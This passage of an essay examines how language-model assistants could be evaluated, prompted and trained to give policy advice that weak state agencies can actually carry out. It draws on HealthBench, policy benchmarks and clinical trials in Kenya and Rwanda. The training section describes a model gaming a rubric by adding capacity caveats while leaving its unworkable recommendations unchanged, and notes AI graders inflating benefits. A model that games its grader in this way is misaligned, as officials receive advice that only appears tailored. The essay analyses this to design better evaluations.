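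The stated conditions are useful only if the official can check them. "This requires political will and strong institutions" is true of almost every reform, so it rules none out. The answer should also leave out conditions that wouldn't change the recommendation, because the two that matter would be hard to spot in a list of 20. Even then, officials can be wrong about their own agency. A minister may wrongly believe that tax returns are digital because the tax authority bought the software.

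### What if a funder requires the standard reform?

Suppose a lender will release a loan only if a country's revenue authority creates a risk-based audit unit within a year, and an official asks a language model to write the plan. If the model replies that the unit is premature, it may be right, but the country still needs the loan. If it writes the usual plan, the loan may come through, but the authority may have to move five of its best auditors into a unit that has no data to work with.

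An honest adviser would help with the plan and start by finding out what the lender requires. The agreement may require a unit and a written method, but not statistical software. If so, the authority could assign two auditors to the unit and begin with its 200 largest firms. Three years of returns from those firms would be 600 files. At half an hour each, typing in the main figures would take 300 hours, or about 40 working days. The two auditors could then look for firms whose reported profits had fallen suddenly or were much lower than their competitors'. The authority would have a small working unit that it could expand later. At 22 audits per auditor a year, it would give up at most 44 audits a year, compared with 110 if it moved five people.

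The plan should tell the lender about these limits. A government may decide that a loan is worth adopting an institutional form it can't yet use, and an adviser can respect that decision while pointing out its drawbacks and who will bear them. But it would be dishonest to help the authority report that it selects audits by risk score when it doesn't, and the lender would then have no reason to change a condition that isn't working.

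The official may have more room to negotiate than the agreement suggests. Lawson (2012), in *Evaluation of Public Financial Management Reform*, studied Burkina Faso, Ghana and Malawi for the African Development Bank and the Swedish and Danish aid agencies. He found that donors could help by pressing for a comprehensive plan and a way to monitor it, but their attempts to dictate the pace or content of reform were ineffective and often counter-productive. CABRI's *Building PFM Capabilities in Africa* gives examples that a lender would recognise, such as governments that adopt new financial systems and still pay wages late. An assistant could help the official use this evidence to propose a different condition, such as completing a set number of audits of large firms.

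Governments sometimes turn down the standard option successfully. Donors advised Georgia to buy a ready-made software package for its treasury, adapted to its needs. Georgia built its own system instead, which proved viable and cost less, according to Taiclet (2018), in *The Political Economy of Public Financial Management*. But this choice also assumed capacity, because Georgia needed programmers who could build the system and would stay to maintain it. An authority that keeps its returns on paper may not have any.

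## How could advice for weak states be evaluated?

To find out whether assistants give weak states workable advice, researchers need a test that marks down answers a government agency couldn't carry out. No such test appears to exist for public policy, but HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, is similar. Part of it measures whether a language model adjusts its advice to limited resources, such as those of a rural clinic that lacks the drugs and scanners of a city hospital.

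HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese health care, reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for grading models' answers, with a median of 11 per conversation.

### How HealthBench grades answers

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, and two of these have close parallels in policy advice. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the 1,097 conversations on *global health* test whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, customs and diseases. The 594 on *context-seeking* test whether it asks for important details that the user left out. A model advising the official who doesn't mention the paper tax returns would need to do both.

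Every criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. Another language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is then

score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide from a British government project, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety instructions, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing medical facts and 2 for being too technical. An answer that ignores her fear and invents a fact, but meets the other criteria, would earn 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 of the 22 points available, or 36%.

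Models improved quickly at first. In OpenAI's original results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%, possibly because they wrote less and so met fewer criteria. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance was a third lower than the averages, and that models still didn't reliably ask for missing details.

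Progress has since slowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores, adjusted for answer length, of 58.3% for Astra and 56.5% for the older GPT-5.5. The 2025 scores weren't adjusted, so they aren't comparable. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between scores reflect flaws in the grading more than in the answers. *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical tests into one index, left out HealthBench because the benchmark barely distinguished between eight current models. Even so, Astra scored only 36.6% on the 1,000 hardest conversations.

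These totals don't show how well models do on global health or context-seeking, and a model can improve overall while getting worse on one subject. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 scored 59.1% on the psychiatric conversations, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 62.0%. Developers could publish separate scores for any theme without running the test again, because they already have a grade for each conversation.

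### What policy benchmarks test instead

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on public policy in China and the United States. More than a third of the questions cover the articles or dates of particular policies, and roughly another third cover the ideas, interests and institutions behind them. Only 711, about 3%, cover how institutions put a policy into practice.

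The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 66%. It did better at applying policies to a situation (about 74%) than at recalling facts about them (about 61%). But most of the questions are multiple-choice or true/false, so a model seldom has to propose anything, and both governments can carry out far more than most governments can. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still recommend risk scores to a tax office that keeps its returns on paper.

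A dataset from Cardiff University comes closer to what an adviser does. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. They gave three models the evidence from each report and asked for a recommendation. Policymaking experts then judged a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations and considered about 60% of them "actionable", meaning that an agency could implement them as part of a policy.

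The experts saw the evidence and a human-written recommendation, but no description of the staff, money or powers of the agency that would have to act. It's also hard to say whether 60% is good without a similar rating of the human-written recommendations. Edwards and colleagues suggest that future work add feasibility "within specific institutional settings" as a criterion, which is the most important one for testing advice to weak states.

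### Change only the agency's capacity

A researcher could ask a model the same question several times, keeping the country and the goal the same and changing only the facts about institutional capacity. In one version, the revenue authority has 40 auditors, paper returns and slow courts. In another, it has 400 auditors, six years of digital returns and courts that settle tax disputes within months. A consistent difference in the advice must then come from the difference in capacity.

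Changing each of the three facts independently gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a question, and comparing the answers would show which facts the model used. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers can differ between runs. With 50 questions and ten runs of each version, the researcher would have 4,000 answers to grade.

The researcher should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the street where the authority has its office. Suppose a model recommends risk scores in 90% of its answers when the returns are digital and in 70% when they are on paper. If moving the office to another street can shift the figure by 15 points, the model has made little use of the information about the returns, despite the 20-point difference.

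This design shows whether the advice changes, but not whether it improves. A model told that returns are on paper might recommend an expensive scanning project that the authority couldn't run either. Stating the facts also draws attention to them, so models may do better on the test than they would with the official's original question. One version should therefore leave the facts out, and the researcher should record whether the model asks for them or states what it has assumed.

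### Check what each recommendation needs

To judge whether the advice is workable, a grader can split an answer into separate recommendations, list what each one requires from the state, and compare the list with a file describing the agency. But almost any reform requires hundreds of things, from a budget line to a working printer, so two careful graders may produce very different lists.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's 2017 book on state capability offers four questions that could make the lists more consistent:

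- Does the task involve many transactions? Teaching does, whereas a few people can set an interest rate.
- Does it require local discretion? A nurse can vaccinate children by following a schedule, but a doctor has to judge what is causing a patient's chest pain.
- Does it impose an obligation? People usually cooperate with staff who provide a service, but may lie to or bribe someone who has come to tax or inspect them.
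- Does it require a method that nobody has worked out yet?

Applied to the work of a revenue authority, the questions might give these answers:

| Task | Many transactions | Local discretion | Obligation | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the registration threshold | No | No | No | No |
| Typing paper returns into a computer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Auditing firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
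| Getting street traders to register and pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

The questions work best when applied to one task at a time, because a reform usually involves several. A grader who considered only how a government sets the rate of a value added tax would overlook the work of checking refund claims.

The questions show how demanding a task is, but not whether a particular agency can do it. For example, auditing gets three yeses, yet the authority already audits firms. The more yeses a task gets, the more evidence the grader should look for in the agency's file that it can do the task.

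The grader can then calculate an *excess rate*:

excess rate = recommendations that exceed the agency's stated capacity ÷ all recommendations

Three of the five measures in the original answer need digital records that the authority doesn't have. A fourth, the tribunal, is also beyond its capacity because firms could appeal the rulings in the same slow courts. Only the higher registration threshold is within the authority's capacity, so the excess rate is four out of five, or 80%. Suppose a revised answer recommends raising the threshold, picking out late filers by hand, typing in the returns of the largest firms, and creating the tribunal. Only the tribunal exceeds the authority's capacity, so the excess rate falls to one in four, or 25%.

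These figures depend on disputable judgements. A tribunal might relieve the slow courts, and a grader who accepted it as a remedy would give the original answer 60% and the revised one zero. The test's designers should settle such cases before they see any answers.

They also need a rule for conditional advice, such as "introduce risk scores once you have three years of digital returns". This advice should count as excess only if the official can't tell whether the condition has been met.

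### Why a second score is needed

An assistant could get a perfect excess rate of zero by advising the official to consult taxpayers and develop a strategy. It could also dilute its mistakes. If the original answer added 15 easy suggestions to its five measures, its excess rate would fall from 80% to 20%, although the authority would still receive four recommendations it couldn't carry out. The test should therefore report the number of unworkable recommendations as well as the rate, and it should estimate how much good the advice would do:

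expected benefit = chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

These invented figures are in millions of dollars:

| Recommendation | Chance | Gain | Cost | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | 5% | 50 | 6 | −3.5 |
| Picking out late filers by hand | 80% | 8 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Developing a strategy | 90% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Under this formula, developing a strategy no longer ranks first, because it achieves nothing. An ambitious reform can still rank well if it is worth the risk. If risk scores had a 25% chance of success, their expected benefit would be 6.5, more than that of picking out late filers by hand. A low excess rate would then be a poor reason to prefer the easier measure.

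Nobody knows these chances and gains precisely, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of ten. Broad categories, such as "no benefit", "some" and "large", would reflect this uncertainty better than figures to one decimal place.

The two scores should also stay separate. HealthBench adds everything together, so good explanations can make up for a serious mistake. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. A policy test could require some minimum benefit before it compares excess rates. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, separately counts answers that contain unsafe advice or leave out something essential to safety. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about five points higher than GPT-5.4 overall (72.1% compared with 66.8%), but the gap in these faults was much larger, at 12.8% of Claude's answers and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's.

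Scoring should also account for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench, OpenAI offsets this by deducting about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and giving shorter answers a bonus. Without a similar adjustment, long lists of reforms might score higher on a policy test meant to discourage them.

### Penalise false assumptions of weakness

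A model could also do well on a test full of weak agencies by assuming that every agency in a poor country is weak. To prevent this, the test should include capable agencies in poor countries and weak ones in rich countries. For each capable agency, graders would list the demanding measures it could carry out and would benefit from. The *missed rate* is the share of those measures that an answer omits or needlessly postpones.

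Suppose the test includes a second revenue authority that could use all four of the demanding measures. Two assistants that ignore the agency's circumstances would make opposite mistakes:

| Assistant | Excess rate for the weak authority | Missed rate for the capable authority |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the five standard measures | 80% | 0% |
| Always gives only simple measures | 0% | 100% |

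An assistant can keep both rates low only by finding out which authority it is advising. An evaluation should weight each mistake by its consequences. A failed value added tax could hurt every exporter in the country, while a capable authority that waits a year to adopt risk scores may lose only some revenue.

Researchers could test for stereotypes more directly by giving a model the same detailed description of an agency twice, set once in Denmark and once in Chad. If the advice for Chad is consistently more modest, the model may be relying on the country's reputation. Some differences could still be justified, for example if Chadian law doesn't let the tax authority see bank records, so the description has to cover the relevant laws.

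Past successes such as Surat's pollution market would make good test cases, because a cautious adviser might have ruled them out. But these cases may be in the models' training data, so researchers would have to disguise the details or find less famous examples.

### Who should grade the answers?

Officials who have introduced a new tax know about problems that a checklist may omit, such as clerks who also keep paper files because they don't trust the computer. They could compare advice from models and human advisers without knowing who wrote it, and mark the steps that would fail in their own offices. No published study appears to have done this with officials from weaker states.

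OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar evaluation with doctors. Physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses. One fault the panel looked for was failing to tailor advice to local health care, which it found less often in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in the physicians'. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the comparison shows that experts can grade this fault separately from other faults.

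Officials would have a harder task than doctors, because a doctor sees the results of many similar treatments, while an official may have introduced only one value added tax, in one country. Officials may also defend a reform because they worked on it. Graders should rate feasibility separately from their overall preference, since the two diverged in the Chinese study of social security. Several people, including front-line staff, should grade each answer, and the results should show where they disagreed. Even Edwards and colleagues' experts, who were judging familiar kinds of public service, often disagreed.

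The criteria would also need local authors. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) examined HealthBench's use in Japan and concluded that translating it wasn't enough, because clinical norms and the health system differ. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for how it weights its criteria. A policy test could cite evidence for each criterion. For example, a criterion might give credit for recommending pollution monitors only if their readings can lead to fines, and cite the earlier trial in which monitors alone had no effect.

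Officials couldn't grade everything by hand, since 4,000 answers with 11 criteria each would require 44,000 decisions. An AI grader could make most of them, and results from medicine are somewhat encouraging. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

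But the choice of grader can change the results considerably. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes using two other models to regrade an OpenAI model on HealthBench. One gave it a score about 7 points above OpenAI's published figure, and the other about 16 points above. Edwards and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Cohere's model both gave higher scores to their own recommendations. In policy, an AI grader might also share the assumptions it is supposed to detect, and accept risk scores without considering how the office stores its returns.

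Officials could write the criteria and describe the agencies, one AI grader could apply the criteria to every answer, and other officials could check a random sample. The criteria should be specific enough that the grader needn't know much about tax offices. For example, "recommends risk scores although the tax returns are on paper" is easier to apply reliably than "recommends something unrealistic".

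### Predict the results of new reforms

Graders can all be wrong in the same way, so it would help to compare a model's judgement with what happens. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this for economic experiments by giving models the researchers' published plans and asking how large each effect would be. The models couldn't search the web, and she used only papers whose results first appeared after the models' training data ended.

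On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Models also gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. Current models' predictions therefore contain some useful information about which policies work, even when the results can't have been in their training data.

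The method has several weaknesses as a test of advice to weak states. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, and researchers often help to run the programmes in them. A ministry working alone may do worse, as Kenya's did with contract teachers. Reforms that never start may never be written up in a paper. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the research plans but could use only 1,459, mostly because the papers didn't report a matching result. Large reforms are even harder to use, because a new tax may take years to show results, and developers will have replaced the model by then.

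Researchers could shorten the wait by asking a model how likely a reform is to be operating by a certain date, such as whether a new tax tribunal will decide 100 cases in its first two years. They could score each forecast by its squared error, (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *r* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% for a tribunal that misses the target scores 0.64. If 30% of such reforms meet their targets, someone who always predicts 30% will average 0.21. A model has to score lower than that to show it can distinguish between reforms.

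Forecasts could also show whether a model's advice takes into account the problems the model can predict. For example, a model might recommend the tribunal in one conversation but, in another, give it a 10% chance of deciding 100 cases.

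## How could models be prompted and trained to fit advice to a state's capacity?

The easiest remedy is for an official to describe the agency in the prompt, which takes only a few sentences. Supplying the model with local documents takes more work, and retraining it takes the most. No published study appears to have compared these remedies for advice about reform, so the closest evidence comes from health care in Kenya and Rwanda.

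### Describe the agency in the question

The official with 40 auditors might start by asking:

> How can our country raise more tax revenue?

A better version would be:

> I work for a revenue authority with 40 auditors. Firms file on paper, and tax disputes take years in court. We can't hire anyone this year, and only parliament can change tax rates. Recommend up to three measures we could start with our present staff. For each one, list the staff, data and legal powers it needs. If a fact I haven't given you would change your advice, ask me for it first.

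The tests described earlier suggest that models use such details only some of the time. The official also has to know which facts matter, and one who knows that risk scores need years of digital returns would already avoid the mistake. Asking the model to list requirements may therefore help more than describing the state's capacity, because the list gives a less experienced official something to check.

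Some of these facts are sensitive. Tax evaders, for example, could benefit from knowing how few firms the authority can audit. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* warns that a provider may store what users enter or use it to train future models. The official could write "fewer than 50 auditors" instead of the exact number and probably get the same advice.

### One prompt for a whole organisation

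An organisation can write the description once and add it to every request. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review decisions by clinical officers. These officers have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the tool shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious risk. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

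Penda adapted the model with prompts instead of retraining it. The prompts describe the clinics, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of each colour. One tells the model not to penalise an officer for omitting a test that only a larger facility would do, and to suggest a referral if the patient needs it. A prompt for tax advice could similarly tell a model not to recommend risk scores to offices that keep returns on paper, and to suggest selecting firms by hand.

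*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which funded it.

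The study compared the tool with no tool at all, so it can't show how much the Kenyan details in the prompt contributed. A generic prompt might have produced much of the improvement. Some officers still wanted more local detail, such as which drugs they could get and what the current Kenyan guidelines recommended.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients. Experts more often approved of the treatment plans written with the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 98% of patients did well even without the tool, so good advice could improve the results only slightly. Reforms fail much more often, so better advice could matter more for them, but the trial is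 a reason not to judge an assistant only by the quality of its plans.

Penda also had capacity that many public agencies lack. It had used electronic records since 2017, and its staff reviewed the model's output and kept revising the prompts. In the first month of the 2025 study, officers who could see the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as officers who couldn't. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The share stayed at about 40% among the other officers. A ministry that installed a similar tool and did nothing else might see little change.

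### When should an assistant ask first?

Penda also found that a tool can ask for too much. Early versions gave red warnings so often for missing details of a patient's history that Penda worried officers would start to ignore them. Penda made the rules more lenient and stopped the tool from requesting tests the clinics didn't have or history that officers didn't normally record. Even so, the median visit in the first study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

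A policy assistant faces the same trade-off, which a simple formula can express:

value of a question = chance that the answer changes the advice × loss avoided − cost of answering

Suppose the wrong advice on audits would waste 100 working days. If there is a 40% chance that learning how the authority stores its returns would change the advice, asking saves 40 days on average, and the official can answer in a minute. A question about the number of regional offices might have a 1% chance of changing the advice, which would save one day on average. The assistant shouldn't ask it if the official would need two days to find out.

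Officials who don't know how to write a detailed prompt would benefit most if assistants asked such questions by default. Developers influence this through published documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The February 2025 version includes a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by thezvi. This is close to what these officials need, but a tax reform rests on hundreds of assumptions, and the guideline doesn't identify the two or three that matter.

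OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Such a rule could help if an official wrongly writes that the country is ready for electronic invoices, but it can't help much if the official doesn't mention invoices and the model's advice assumes, without saying so, that firms can send them.

According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models, Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That is a good reason not to hide ambitious options from an official in a poor country, but the official can only decide well if they know what each option requires. Anthropic also described supplementary guidelines, on subjects such as medical advice, that often give Claude context it lacks by default. A similar guideline on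 government reform could have Claude check who would carry out a reform and what records they have.

A general instruction not to flatten the differences between societies would solve only part of the problem, because it would protect people's values but include no information about what a particular office can do. A model could follow it by treating zakat as a religious duty and still recommend linking the taxpayer database to the banks, even if the tax office couldn't do that.

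### Give the model local documents

With *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Typically, it splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A revenue authority could add its budgets, staff lists and audit reports to the collection, so that officials wouldn't have to describe the office in every prompt.

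The documents may not exist in a usable form, because core administrative data in most poorer countries are fragmented, as the IGC points out. They may also describe the state as it should be. A staffing plan might list 60 auditors when the authority has filled only 40 posts, and a budget might include money the treasury never released. Payroll records, actual spending and auditors' findings are usually better evidence of what an office can do, though a payroll can include people who never come to work.

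Retrieval can make this problem worse. If the official asks how to select firms for audit, the passage closest in meaning may come from a strategy that promised risk scores. Retrieval may miss a report that the computers have been broken since March, because the report may not mention audits. The program could deal with this by including a short summary of staff, records and recent audit findings with every question.

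The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes a retrieval-based tool that aims to fit its advice to each country's capacity. It covers only AI policy. A government first answers questions about its existing measures, such as whether it has an AI strategy or a training programme for public servants. The tool identifies gaps, then searches a collection covering more than 80 jurisdictions for examples of how other countries have addressed them. Users can select a document and question a language model about it, and the tool displays the original pages beside the answer.

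The OECD consulted officials on the design. Those in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East asked for some questions to be conditional, so that a country can skip questions about measures that assume capacity it hasn't built. African participants wanted recommendations to acknowledge limited resources. In interviews, officials and aid agency staff said the hardest step was turning a strategy into action, especially with limited technical, legal and budgetary capacity.

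Despite these efforts, the questionnaire mostly records whether a measure exists. The possible answers are "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes/Implemented". A country whose oversight body never meets could answer "Yes", while one that handles complaints well through an existing regulator might appear to have a gap. A government that tried to fill every gap could end up with something like Bangladesh's seven proposed regulators. The tool lets users choose their priorities, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

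The tool also matches countries by location more than by capacity. It gives priority to examples from the user's United Nations regional group, and the Asia-Pacific group includes both Singapore and Myanmar. Governments submit the examples voluntarily, and the OECD doesn't check whether the policies worked. Three language models screen each example for relevance, and OECD analysts review uncertain cases. Relevance is much easier to establish than success, because an official plan for a new agency is relevant even if the agency never opened.

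Where appropriate, the tool names the organisation responsible for a policy, so an official can call and ask how many staff the work takes. This simple feature may be the tool's most useful. The OECD plans to add more examples from lower-income economies and factsheets on implementation. The OECD did no formal end-to-end user testing before the first release, so there is little evidence yet on whether governments make better decisions with the tool.

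Officials can supplement any such tool themselves. The five principles in *CRAFT* are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under fairness, policymakers should identify who or what a model has under-represented and look elsewhere for the missing information. For a tax reform, this could mean talking to the clerks who file the returns. Rigour means checking a model's claims against original sources and human expertise, and accountability means that a named person answers for each decision. A ministry could also have that person check that the state has the staff and records to carry out the policy, though the principles don't specifically require this.

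### Reward advice that fits the agency

Developers could also train a model to give workable advice without a special prompt. They would need realistic questions, descriptions of the agencies, and criteria for a good answer. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) shows how to collect similar material for healthcare. In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions based on cases they typically see, and 5,609 of these were usable. The researchers graded answers with an existing rubric, to which they had added a criterion for understanding the local context after consulting people in Rwanda.

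As in preference training, the developer would adjust the model towards answers that score well. The danger is that the model learns to recite caveats and leaves its recommendations unchanged. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for each relevant measure and 3 points for acknowledging limited capacity. A second version of the rubric also deducts 6 points for each measure the agency can't carry out. The authority with 40 auditors can carry out only one of the five standard measures, so three possible answers would score as follows:

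| Answer | First rubric | With deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard measures | 20 | −4 |
| Five standard measures and a caveat | 23 | −1 |
| Two workable measures and a caveat | 11 | 11 |

Under the first rubric, the model gets the best score by adding "success will depend on adequate staff and digital records" to the original list. Only the second rubric rewards it for changing the advice.

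A developer could discourage caveats that don't change the advice by training the model on paired descriptions of weak and strong agencies, like those proposed for testing. Researchers could then delete the caveats from each answer and ask an expert which agency it was written for. If the expert does no better than guessing, the model hasn't learned to fit its advice to the agency's capacity.

Practitioners' grades are also biased. In Rwanda, the evaluators scored all five models above local doctors and nurses, and seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. User satisfaction isn't a safe substitute. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they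 thought they needed. Likewise, an official who wants a modern tax tribunal may rate an assistant highly for recommending one.

Expert grading is also expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid evaluators $9.17 per assessment. At that price, grading 500,000 answers during training would cost almost $4.6 million, so a developer would probably use an AI grader for most of them. In the first Penda study, doctors and GPT-4.1 both estimated how much the tool had reduced errors:

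| Type of error | Doctors' estimate | GPT-4.1's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 47% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% |

GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger benefit than the doctors' did for three of the four types. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Officers with the tool had revised their records in response to one language model, and then another graded them. GPT-4.1 agreed with individual doctors at least as often as the doctors agreed with each other, yet its estimates for history and treatment were much higher than theirs. Agreement with experts therefore doesn't prove that an AI grader is safe to train against, since a model could learn to score well without becoming more useful to officials.

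Records of failed reforms could provide a more objective standard, but adding evaluations to the training text might only make a model better at writing evaluations. It would be more useful to tell the model what the government knew beforehand, ask for a recommendation, and score the answer against what happened later. For Kenya's contract teachers, the model would be told that the ministry paid salaries late and that the teachers' union was strong. A good answer would plan for the union's opposition and retain the training for school committees.

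Even then, the model could learn the wrong lesson. If a reform failed because ministers didn't want it, as some of Uganda's seem to have, the model might conclude that the staff were incapable. Some reforms that failed were also reasonable risks at the time. The training examples, like the test cases, should therefore include demanding reforms that succeeded.

### Would a regional model do better?

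The most expensive remedy is to build a model for a particular country or region. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o on Chinese social security is not clear evidence that this works, because R1 is also newer and reasons at length, so its lead may not come from its Chinese training.

In Rwanda the order was reversed, with GPT-4o averaging 4.53 out of 5 on questions in English and DeepSeek-R1 averaging 4.16. This is consistent with R1's advantage being specific to China, but it is weak evidence because giving health advice and planning reforms are different tasks. Meditron, a model specialised in medicine, scored only 3.99 and gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. The IGC similarly cautions that large general-purpose models may often outperform smaller specialised ones.

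To test whether training on a country's policy documents improves a model's advice, a developer could train one copy of the model further on those documents and another on the same amount of unrelated text in the same language. If the first copy then gave better advice, the documents would be the likely reason.

The content of the documents would matter too. A model trained on a government's strategies might learn the names of its agencies but still give advice that relies on them working as planned. One trained mostly on Chinese policy might recommend policies that require officials to make delivery platforms share their data, even in countries where officials can't do so. For advice to a weak state, a few hundred honest audit reports could be more useful than a large library of national plans, and a ministry could test the reports with retrieval before paying to train a model.
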